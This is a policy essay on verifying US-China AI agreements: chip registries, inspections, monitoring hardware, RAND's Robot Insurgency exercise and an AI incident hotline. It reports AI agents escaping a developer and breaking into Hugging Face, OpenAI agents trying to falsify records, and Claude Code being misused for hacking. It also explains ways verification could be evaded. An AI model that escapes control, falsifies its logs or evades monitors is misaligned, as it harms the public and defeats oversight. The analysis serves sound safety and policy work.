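A registry would record where each advanced AI chip is and who owns it. Marsh thinks the United States could start one alone, using its intelligence agencies to gather information abroad and the Defense Production Act to demand it from companies at home. The two countries could later compare lists. If China declared 900,000 chips and the United States estimated a million, inspectors would know to look for roughly 100,000 more.

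New chips are easier to check because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. China's own chip factories are known, but counting their output would require China to let inspectors in.

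Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China but doesn't know exactly who has them. Ten thousand hidden chips would be less than 1% of that 1.12 million.

Timing a chip's replies can also help to verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is close. A chip that answers a server in Tokyo within five milliseconds must be within about 750 kilometres, so it cannot be in Shanghai. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but feasible with existing technology, and not invasive. It proposes the method for enforcing export controls, and using it there would also be a useful trial for a treaty. If a chip never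 replies, however, the method cannot show where it is, and somebody still has to go and look for it.

A registry reveals less information than most other checks. In theory, a rival could use the locations it lists to pick targets for an attack. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Going inside

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count a random sample of chips, check seals and cameras for tampering, and look for hidden rooms during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Most also allow "challenge" inspections of suspicious sites at short notice.

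Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing. To check that, inspectors could ask a company to describe a training run and hand over intermediate results, then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on chips that both governments trust. If the company lied, the results should not match. Researchers have shown that a company might be able to fake records for this test, so inspectors would need further tests to catch the fakes.

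Repeating a training run requires the model, the data and the code, the things a company most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues propose doing it in a sealed cluster. The inspecting country would supply and guard the machines inside, and the country under inspection would control everything that leaves the building. The cluster could take in plenty of data but would release little more than "complies" or "does not comply". Nobody has run such a cluster between rival states. American companies may object to inspection as strongly as Chinese companies, since OpenAI let METR publish only thirty snippets of its agents' reasoning.

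### Devices on and beside the chips

A chip could also record its own use. Many advanced chips already have secure boot, which is meant to let them run only approved basic software. That software could make the chip sign a record of each job, which the owner could not forge or delete. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on private data that neither shows the other. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic.

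Features built into chips would give the most exact picture, but they are not secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Under a treaty, these features would have to withstand a government that owns the chips and has time to take them apart. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Trust is also low on both sides. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip.

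Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because the two countries could design them together and attach them to existing chips. A power meter, for example, shows roughly how hard the chips are working. A cluster of 100,000 chips running for a 30-day month provides 72 million chip-hours, and declared jobs should account for nearly all of them. With a 10% error, though, an operator could hide 7.2 million chip-hours, more than twice the roughly 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

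Devices that read the data passing between chips could be more precise, but capturing all of it would require engineers to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording only what enters and leaves the cluster. The inspecting country would store short digital fingerprints of that data, and the owner would keep the data itself for a year. If a dispute arose, the owner could not alter the data without it failing to match the fingerprints. This could show that a cluster ran nothing undeclared, but not whether the declared work was allowed.

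### Data centres that cannot train

Unplugging a data centre is the surest way to stop it from training a forbidden model, but it also stops the owner from earning money. Marsh expects AI companies to be very powerful by the time governments negotiate a serious limit, and to fight any plan that cuts off their main source of revenue. He therefore wants the American government to pay for a package that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones.

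Such a package could use equipment that slows the connections between groups of chips. Training one large model requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data constantly, so slower connections would make a large training run impractical. Customers should notice little, because the chips that answer them can work in small groups. Five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include limits of this kind.

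However, the distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. In much of today's training, a model attempts many problems and is then trained on the attempts that worked. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference. A refitted data centre could produce them in bulk and send them to a small hidden site for the final training step, unless somebody also monitored the data leaving the building.

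Nobody has yet built a working package. Marsh suggests starting with trials at small American data centres and estimates that a full programme would need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

Limits on research itself would be even harder to check, because a good algorithm takes up almost no space and researchers can try out many ideas on modest clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how inspectors might check such limits, and acknowledges that the work could also help people evade them.

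### How long a check stays good enough

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring known chips and tracking new ones should still work fairly well as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, since inspectors deal with each chip individually. But finding hidden data centres becomes intractable, because the sites get smaller and there are more buildings to search. Counting the chips early would help a lot. If no new chips could leak out, inspectors would have to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement began.

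Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that breaks the agreement later has more chips to use. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. The faster it could catch up, the more monitoring the leader needs to deter it, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the first day.

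The AI Futures Project's version of Plan A includes a five-year pause, much longer than any of these. But those figures are illustrations, and they assume that computing power keeps doubling every six months. Governments could slow that growth by limiting the production of chips as well as their use, an option that Baker and colleagues mention but call costly. They doubt that anyone can prevent a given dangerous ability forever, and see verification as a way to give countries time to build defences before the ability spreads.

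Even good monitoring will sometimes produce ambiguous evidence of a violation, such as a power reading that is slightly too high. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, from mildest to most severe: a request for an explanation, a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary halt at one cluster, and partial penalties. Governments would do well to agree on such steps in advance, so that a president does not have to choose between ignoring ambiguous evidence and ending the agreement.

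### The case against arms control for AI

Gan counts the money and staff that monitoring takes, but not the secrets it reveals. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House collection, see those secrets as the main problem. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so an inspector has to look very closely to tell them apart. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who looks that closely sees far more than the treaty covers.

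Nuclear technology differs on both counts. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or its financial system. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI". They argue that checking advanced models would probably mean disclosing algorithms, training data and plans for using them, and that no great power would accept this, however friendly relations became.

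Inspectors would also have less to measure with AI than with missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used a neutron detector to tell one type of missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where no instrument can show in advance that a system will do harm. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, but not all experts would accept the results yet.

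The objection is very strong against rules about what AI may be used for. One example is the agreement Bessent described after Shenzhen, to keep humans involved in military decisions. To check it, an American would have to watch Chinese officers at work in their command posts.

The objection that inspectors can't tell military AI from civilian AI is weaker against limits on the size of training runs. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity and heat, and a cap on computing power applies equally to an army and a bank. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses large training runs as a stand-in for dangerous AI because nobody understands the dangers well enough to ban them directly. The rule may miss its target, since a small model could turn out to be dangerous and a huge one harmless. Baker and colleagues admit that verification cannot show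 whether governments have chosen the right rule.

Sealed clusters and Confidential Computing are meant to let an inspector confirm that a company has kept the rules without seeing its algorithms. If they worked, Vaynman and Volpe would be wrong to treat disclosure as unavoidable. But Baker and colleagues, in a working paper that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, expect that cheats will be able to defeat the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. For now, the sceptics are right about any deal that depends on those layers.

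Vaynman and Volpe still see a way to cooperate. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for instance with digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. They point out that governments have separated military and civilian technology before. American and Soviet missiles and space rockets were much alike at first, but became easier to tell apart when the armed forces moved their missiles into remote underground silos and civilian rockets stayed above ground. Companies might join the cartel for access to government contracts.

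The cartel could make an arms race between the two militaries less secretive, but it would do little about loss of control. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face was a civilian system in a company's test, so a watermark on military AI would have made no difference. To reduce that danger, China and the United States would need rules for civilian laboratories too. The rules they could check soonest are the least ambitious, such as declaring their large data centres and letting each other count the chips inside.

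## What if an AI escapes control while the two countries are rivals?

Neither country lets the other's inspectors into its data centres today, so an AI system could escape its developer while each government knows little about what the other is running. If the system attacked power grids or vehicles, American officials would first have to work out whether they were facing an accident or a war. RAND rehearsed this problem in its Robot Insurgency exercise.

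### Four meetings about one attack

Smith and colleagues report that RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. As in Two Moonshots, each run was a two-hour simulated meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, where top officials agree on advice for the president. Each participant represented the interests of an assigned post but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it.

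Fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The table separates the most senior officials, or "principals", from other government staff.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
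| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The first turn begins after a huge cyberattack on American self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The committee's options include taking military action against states that might be involved and shutting down digital systems to contain the damage.

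A week later in the game, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

### Why the culprit mattered so much

In all four runs, participants argued about who had most likely caused the attack, because their advice depended on it. If China had done it, they would consider it an act of war and want to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they might want a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they would want to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread.

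Participants thought the United States could not mobilise around Taiwan while asking Beijing for deep cooperation on a global emergency. Waiting for better evidence was also risky because more attacks might follow, and participants said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action.

Misidentifying the attacker could be disastrous. If Washington mobilised against China when an escaped AI was to blame, it would lose the partner it most needed, and Beijing might conclude that the Americans had released the AI. If Washington cooperated with China when China was the attacker, it might reveal to Beijing which American networks were failing.

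But officials can ask Beijing what it knows before they choose between these responses. A phone call reveals little to Beijing except that Washington is unsure. Participants in all four runs said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and that it would help to have a back channel to Beijing on the subject before a crisis.

Even a good investigation might not settle who was to blame, because who made the model, who operated it and what intention lay behind the attack are separate questions. Threat Beat's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes a hacking campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025. The group tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attacking about thirty targets, and automated 80–90% of the work. An investigator who identified only the model would have suspected an American company.

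The model in the Hugging Face break-in was also American, but nobody had ordered the attack. If those agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's network instead, Chinese investigators would have found an American model at work and might well have blamed Washington.

### What the players would have done anyway

Whoever was to blame, the participants would have strengthened the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolated data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and made plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

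Participants doubted that the government could do much of this at short notice. In every run they questioned whether it could shut down dangerous machines on a large scale, and they asked whether it could stop only the riskiest ones. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Companies own and run many of these machines, some of which are imported, so officials would need the companies' help. Some participants wanted physical off switches in case the attacker had taken over the software. Participants in two runs also discussed how such switches might affect security and civil rights.

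They also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, find out who owned it, and tell an accident from an attack. Most of the expertise is in AI companies, so some suggested partnering with them. That could be awkward if the partner's own model was suspected of causing the incident. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in RAND's European exercises had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share.

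Participants asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos. They also wanted ways to attack the AI agents, ranging from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulses, which disable electronics over a wide area.

The missing plans included rules of engagement for fighting an AI, a way to keep developing defensive AI during the attack, and procedures for emergency diplomacy. Participants in two runs also wanted a plan for talking to the public but could not agree on what to tell people to do. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

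Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had by the second turn. If they are right, most of the useful work has to happen before the crisis. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a separate RAND report, makes similar recommendations, including more AI expertise in government and more resilient infrastructure.

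### How much the exercise proves

Robot Insurgency is better evidence of what officials would lack than of what they would do. RAND ran the exercise only four times, invited people it considered suitable, and changed the scenario slightly between runs. Its analysts based the findings on notes of the discussions and did not count votes. They do not say which findings came from which group, so it is unclear whether the run with only current and former officials went differently.

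The events were also fictional, and RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control. The players learned for certain within a week that AI agents were responsible, whereas real investigators might still be arguing about the cause. Nobody played China, so the exercise cannot show whether Beijing would have helped. Still, players in all four runs wanted Chinese cooperation, which is more persuasive because RAND had invited people from the military and the intelligence community, who have no obvious bias towards trusting Beijing.

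Crisis exercises may affect whom officials suspect in a real crisis. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a July 2026 exercise with members of two House committees. A bipartisan group played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. This practice is useful because China often hacks American networks. But officials who have rehearsed only Chinese attacks may be too quick to blame China when an escaped AI is responsible.

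### What a useful warning would contain

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September could make attribution easier, because a country that has lost control of a system knows things about it that the victims do not. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which relays a Reuters report, the early proposal covered warnings about rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and messages telling the rival that an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack.

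Warnings about rogue AI could help the United States and China even when the victim is a third country. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If American officials had early details of such a case, they could share them to help Chinese engineers check their own networks.

The questions that came up in Robot Insurgency suggest what a warning should contain. The recipient needs to know which system escaped, who was running it, when they lost control, which networks it has entered and what it might attack next. The recipient's engineers need to know how to recognise the system, what stops it and whom to call with questions. The sender should also explain what its armed forces are doing, so that the recipient does not mistake precautions for preparations to attack.

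A government could share most of this information without revealing how the AI system works. Defenders can use the network addresses an agent connects from, the passwords it has stolen and the traces it leaves on a machine without seeing its weights or training methods. The software flaws it exploits are more sensitive because the sender's own spies may be using them. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the channel could stay useful when tensions rose, but that its durability would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information.

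### Why the other government might not believe it

A country that had attacked on purpose could falsely claim that it had lost control of an AI system. Suppose Washington thinks a cyberattack from China is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, and Beijing then reports such a loss of control. If Beijing would report this after 90% of accidents but also after 60% of deliberate attacks, the report raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 60%.

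Now suppose Beijing also hands over server logs and lets American engineers question the developers. If it would do this after half of real accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, the probability of an accident rises to about 91%. The probability rises because an attacker would be reluctant to provide this evidence.

An early warning is also easier to believe. If Beijing reports a runaway system before Americans have noticed anything, Beijing gives up the surprise that a deliberate attacker would want. American engineers can then check whether the system behaves as Beijing described.

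Even an honest government could pass on false evidence. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of what they had done, so a runaway system might alter the logs before anyone sent them. It would be safer to send records from several sources, including some the system could not access.

A history of accurate reports about minor accidents would help too. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face a serious emergency.

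### Why a government might stay silent

Governments cannot report accidents they don't know about, and in July even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack. Triolo thinks both countries first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

A government might also know that an AI has escaped and say nothing. The Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. AI agents that attack through computers in other countries may be much harder to trace to their source than radioactive fallout, so a government could be more tempted to stay silent.

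Suppose that reporting an accident would do a government 10 units of harm, through embarrassment, compensation and lost secrets, while getting caught after hiding it would do 40. The government then expects less harm from staying silent if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. If the other government promises to be lenient about prompt reports, and this reduces the harm from reporting to 4 units, staying silent is better only if that chance is below 10%. A company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to tell its own government.

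A government whose power grid was failing might also stay silent for fear that its main rival would attack. Participants in Robot Insurgency worried that other states would exploit a weakened United States, and Chinese leaders would presumably have the same worry about Washington.

### When Beijing did not answer

The leaders of the United States and China have had a hotline since 1998, and their defence ministries have had one since 2008. Two past crises show why a working hotline may not be enough.

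On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the Americans made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. Each government blamed the other's pilot. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior officials in Beijing. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the US government wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission.

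Both governments at least knew from the start whose aircraft had collided, and were arguing about who was at fault. China's leaders depended for the facts on their armed forces, which had reason to blame the American pilot. In an AI emergency, officials would likewise depend on the company whose system had escaped. They would also have less time, because rogue agents could keep spreading while diplomats negotiated over an apology.

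On 4 February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China said it was a civilian research airship that the wind had blown off course, but the United States said it was there to spy. The same day, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

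Beijing chose not to use an available line. American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety device for crises, while China seems to treat contact partly as something to withhold in protest. It had also cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. China could stop using an AI channel in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, when misreading a cyberattack would be most dangerous.

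The US government also did not believe China's claim that the balloon had drifted over the United States by accident. In June 2023 the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected information while it was over the country. That does not prove it had drifted there by accident, but China had given Washington little evidence on which to judge.

In 2001 and 2023, China was angry at the United States and lost little by waiting to answer the phone. It would have a much stronger reason to answer if rogue AI agents were loose in its power stations.

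### The line between Washington and Moscow

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the new channel to a nuclear hotline. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, also cites Cold War hotlines as a way for rivals to manage shared risks without a broad agreement.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963. They used teleprinters because written messages gave leaders time to think and made misunderstandings in translation less likely. Operators tested the line every hour.

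The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area only to investigate. The Soviets could watch the planes, so they did not have to rely on his word. A US-China channel for AI incidents would carry similar messages, but they would often be harder to check.

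The hotline did not oblige either government to report an accident, so in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1988 they opened risk reduction centres, staffed around the clock, to exchange routine notices of events such as missile launches. This gave officials regular practice in sending and reading messages when nothing was wrong.

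Nuclear weapons were easier to cover in an agreement in one respect, because governments owned them and usually knew where they were. An AI system may belong to a private company and may copy itself onto machines in many countries before any official knows.

### The unfinished channel

In mid-November the United States and China were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. American specialists who spoke to VOA differ on what should trigger a warning. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

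Triolo's threshold would catch more accidents early but might produce too many reports to read. Chan's would be easier to manage, but an incident like the July break-in might not qualify. The governments could use both by having technical staff exchange reports of even minor breaches and pass only the worst to senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

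More ambitious plans may have to wait. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. But the two countries need some arrangement in place before an emergency, because in the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, international negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun.

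The hotline could also fail. One group in Robot Insurgency pointed out that rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they might be able to block or forge a warning. Washington and Moscow encrypted their first hotline with single-use keys delivered through their embassies, and a hotline for AI emergencies may need a similarly low-tech safeguard.

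## Which steps serve both aims, and which cannot wait?

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. An agreement to limit AI would take longer, because it would need inspectors, equipment and laws that do not exist yet. A government might start early on steps that take years, such as protecting data centres against foreign spies, or on steps that get harder with delay, such as counting chips.

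The table sorts the main steps. The times are rough judgements, and an emergency could shorten some of them.

| Step | For diplomacy | For preparation | Time needed | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define an AI incident | Helps | Helps | Months | The next accident may come first |
| Hire technical staff | Helps | Helps | Months to a year | Most other steps go more slowly |
| Set up a congressional committee on AGI | Helps somewhat | Helps | Months to set up, up to two years to run | Congress may have to act before it understands the subject |
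| Start a chip registry | Helps | Helps somewhat | About a year for a first version | There are more chips to find |
| Agree on safety protocols with China | Helps | Helps somewhat | A year or more | Modest |
| Protect model weights from foreign states | Mixed | Helps | Several years | Nobody can undo a theft |
| Build equipment that stops data centres from training models | Helps | Helps a little | Several years | A pause would mean unplugging chips |
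| Make power, water and hospitals more resilient | Little effect | Helps | Years | An attack does more damage |

### People who understand the technology

Officials need to be able to judge an AI system for themselves, both to talk with China and to prepare for an accident at home. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can test models and set thresholds, an endorsement by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". If Beijing warned of a runaway system and nobody in Washington could assess the warning, the channel would be of little use. Without that ability, officials would also struggle to decide when to shut down an American system.

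Marsh thinks only a handful of people in the federal government understood where AI was heading in 2025. That may be too harsh, since he is partly counting people who share his expectation of very fast progress. But the officials and experts in RAND's exercises also wanted the government to have more expertise of its own.

Marsh's main proposal is a Joint Select Committee on AGI, a small group from both houses of Congress. It would spend up to two years investigating what AI companies are doing and how the country should prepare for rapid progress. It could hold hearings, subpoena company leaders, handle confidential information and hire specialist staff. He argues that the existing committees are too large and busy for this, and that AGI affects the work of nearly all of them.

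The committee could also help with diplomacy. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and few senators now know enough to judge one. Many members of Congress stay in office longer than a president, so the committee could preserve some knowledge when the administration changes.

Congress has tried something similar before. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw nuclear weapons and nuclear power from 1946 to 1977 and had access to closely guarded secrets. Critics came to see it as too friendly to the industry. An AGI committee that got most of its information from AI companies could become too friendly to them, which is a good reason to give it a fixed term and its own experts.

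The immediate obstacle is that some incoming committee leaders do not want to lose jurisdiction to a special panel on AI. The executive branch can move faster because it already has the legal authority to hire. Marsh suggests a reserve corps of AI specialists under the Defense Production Act, direct appointments, and secondments from universities and nonprofits, which can keep paying most of the specialists' salaries. He would send people first to the White House and the Commerce Department, especially CAISI, which tests models, and BIS, which runs the chip controls.

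Pay is a problem, since AI companies offer far more than the government can. Marsh also warns against hiring only people who agree with the administration, or putting specialists under managers who know little about AI. A more capable government could also use its expertise to regulate badly or take control of the industry, though Marsh considers this a minor risk compared with company leaders gathering power in secret. Someone who worries less about AI and more about the state might reasonably disagree.

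New staff could also watch for AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best systems. It notes that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment, so officials who wait for an announcement could miss it.

### Why better locks can hide more

Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights has the model. A company can make theft harder by keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access to them and limiting how much data can leave the data centre. If the weights fill one terabyte and the data centre can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy them over the network, which gives the company time to notice.

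A company could take some of these measures within months. Keeping out the most capable foreign intelligence services is much harder and would require changes to buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Specialists call that standard SL5, the top of a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024.

Such protection would guard the American lead and make it harder for an AI system to escape. But outsiders learn what a company is building partly through leaks and thefts. Marsh remarks that "bad security is kind of like transparency". He fears that a very secure laboratory could use its best AI to design better AI, again and again, before any government noticed. Hugging Face learned of the unreleased prototype behind the July break-in only by being attacked.

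Better security can also make racing more attractive. In the worked example from RAND's two-country model, a country that expected to steal the winner's AI model might value second place at 60 instead of 20, and its gain from hurrying would fall from 16 to 8. That is less than the 10 it would lose by hurrying, so mutual restraint would become stable. Good security would return the gain to 16, and each country would again do better to race.

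This is a poor reason to leave weights unprotected, because criminals could steal them too, and a stolen model comes without the monitoring its developer built around it. A better solution is for a company to protect its weights but tell the government how capable its best internal model is, how much computing power it uses and how much of its research is done by AI. California already requires companies to summarize the risks from models they use in-house, and the auditors that companies promised under the White House accord could check such reports.

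### What rivals can study together

Researchers in the two countries often cooperate even when their governments do not. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese scientists work together more than those of any other two countries. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American work on the subject has no foreign author.

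The paper examines four risks of working on safety with a rival:

- The research might make AI more capable everywhere.
- It might help the rival catch up.
- It might reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

The table applies them to two kinds of work. "Protocols" here means written rules and good practices, such as a common way to report accidents.

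| Risk | Tests of AI systems | Shared protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Makes AI more capable everywhere | Low, though developers may chase high scores | Low, because protocols mostly record what people already know |
| Helps the rival catch up | High for methods that draw out a model's full ability | Low |
| Reveals other secrets | High for hacking, low for false or biased answers | Low if the subject is not too sensitive |
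| Gives a chance to do harm | Low for a shared list of questions, higher for joint testing | Low, though a country can push standards that favour its own companies |

Testing carries more risk because a method for measuring an ability can also improve it. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and developers now build the instruction into some products. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack.

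Even research with no obvious military use can help a rival. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, partly so that people can tell whether it is safe. RAND notes that such research has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are most valuable to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese companies are under American export controls.

Bucknall and colleagues therefore expect it to be easier to cooperate on protocols and ways to verify claims about AI systems than on testing or shared infrastructure. This is awkward for Treasury Secretary Bessent, who wants the two governments to exchange testing practices. He could start with less sensitive tests, such as those for false or biased answers, but these have little to do with loss of control. Tests of whether an agent stops when its task turns out to be impossible fall somewhere in between. They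 are directly relevant to what went wrong in July and reveal much less than a test that shows how an agent breaks out of its sandbox.

A common definition of an AI incident looks like an especially useful protocol, since the new channel still lacks one. The two countries could also agree on standards for protecting model weights, including ways for an outsider to confirm that a company meets the standards without seeing the weights. Governments have long worked together on encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret. The standards for weights would have to be general enough not to reveal either country's weaknesses to the other.

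The paper compares risks but does not compare benefits. Shared protocols may be safe partly because they contain little that is new, and officials could spend years writing documents that don't change how laboratories work. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent exchanges between the two governments' technical experts, separate from negotiations over export controls. That way, neither country would have to give something up to share a finding. Limits on releasing models might come later, once the experts had built some trust.

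### Locks for the enemy's weapons

American officials faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing the locks with the Soviet Union would protect Americans too, because a rebellious Soviet officer would be less able to start a war. But explaining the locks might reveal how American weapons worked.

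The United States shared the basic designs of the early locks. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it did so because both countries clearly stood to benefit and because the locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive details about the weapons.

Sharing more advanced locks proved harder. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had considered giving them to Pakistan after the September 2001 attacks but decided the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials might also have suspected that an American lock contained a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. The United States provided training and other equipment instead.

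Chinese engineers could be equally suspicious of American safety software. A simple idea is easier to share than software, because they can build their own version of it. OpenAI, for example, could explain its rule for pausing work after a severe alert without revealing how its models work.

Unlike a lock on a bomb, though, some safety methods also make the technology more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has improved both safety and performance. Americans would have good reason to hesitate before giving a rival a new method like it.

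### Keeping the option open

A 2025 RAND paper examines the two governments' incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation across five problems that AGI could create: powerful new weapons, shifts in national power, amateurs who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts on its own, and instability. The countries are rivals over weapons and national power, but neither gains if a terrorist makes a pathogen or an AI system escapes.

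According to RAND, the paper concludes that at least some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid bad outcomes. It also concludes that cooperation would likely take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort", and that this effort is urgent.

Another RAND paper, summarised in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), is about planning for cooperation that may never happen. It proposes five possible lines of effort, on the premise that keeping future engagement possible serves American interests.

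That premise can hold even if a deal is unlikely. Suppose preparing for one uses resources worth 2 units, and there is a 10% chance that both governments will want it. The deal would be worth 60 units if they had prepared and 20 if they had to improvise. Preparing then has a 10% chance of adding 40 units, an average gain of 4, which is twice the value of the resources used. The result changes if preparing takes the best engineers away from safety work, or if the other government uses the preparations to gather secrets.

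### More chips, more places to hide them

Delay may make a deal harder to check because, according to Marsh, the world will contain far more computing power and China will make more of its own chips.

A registry that missed 1% of today's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would leave out 200,000. If the number of chips doubled twice, the same 1% would be 800,000. The growing gap matters less for a rule about the very largest models, because those models keep growing too. But if a model of some fixed size turns out to be dangerous, hiding enough chips to train it would get easier every year.

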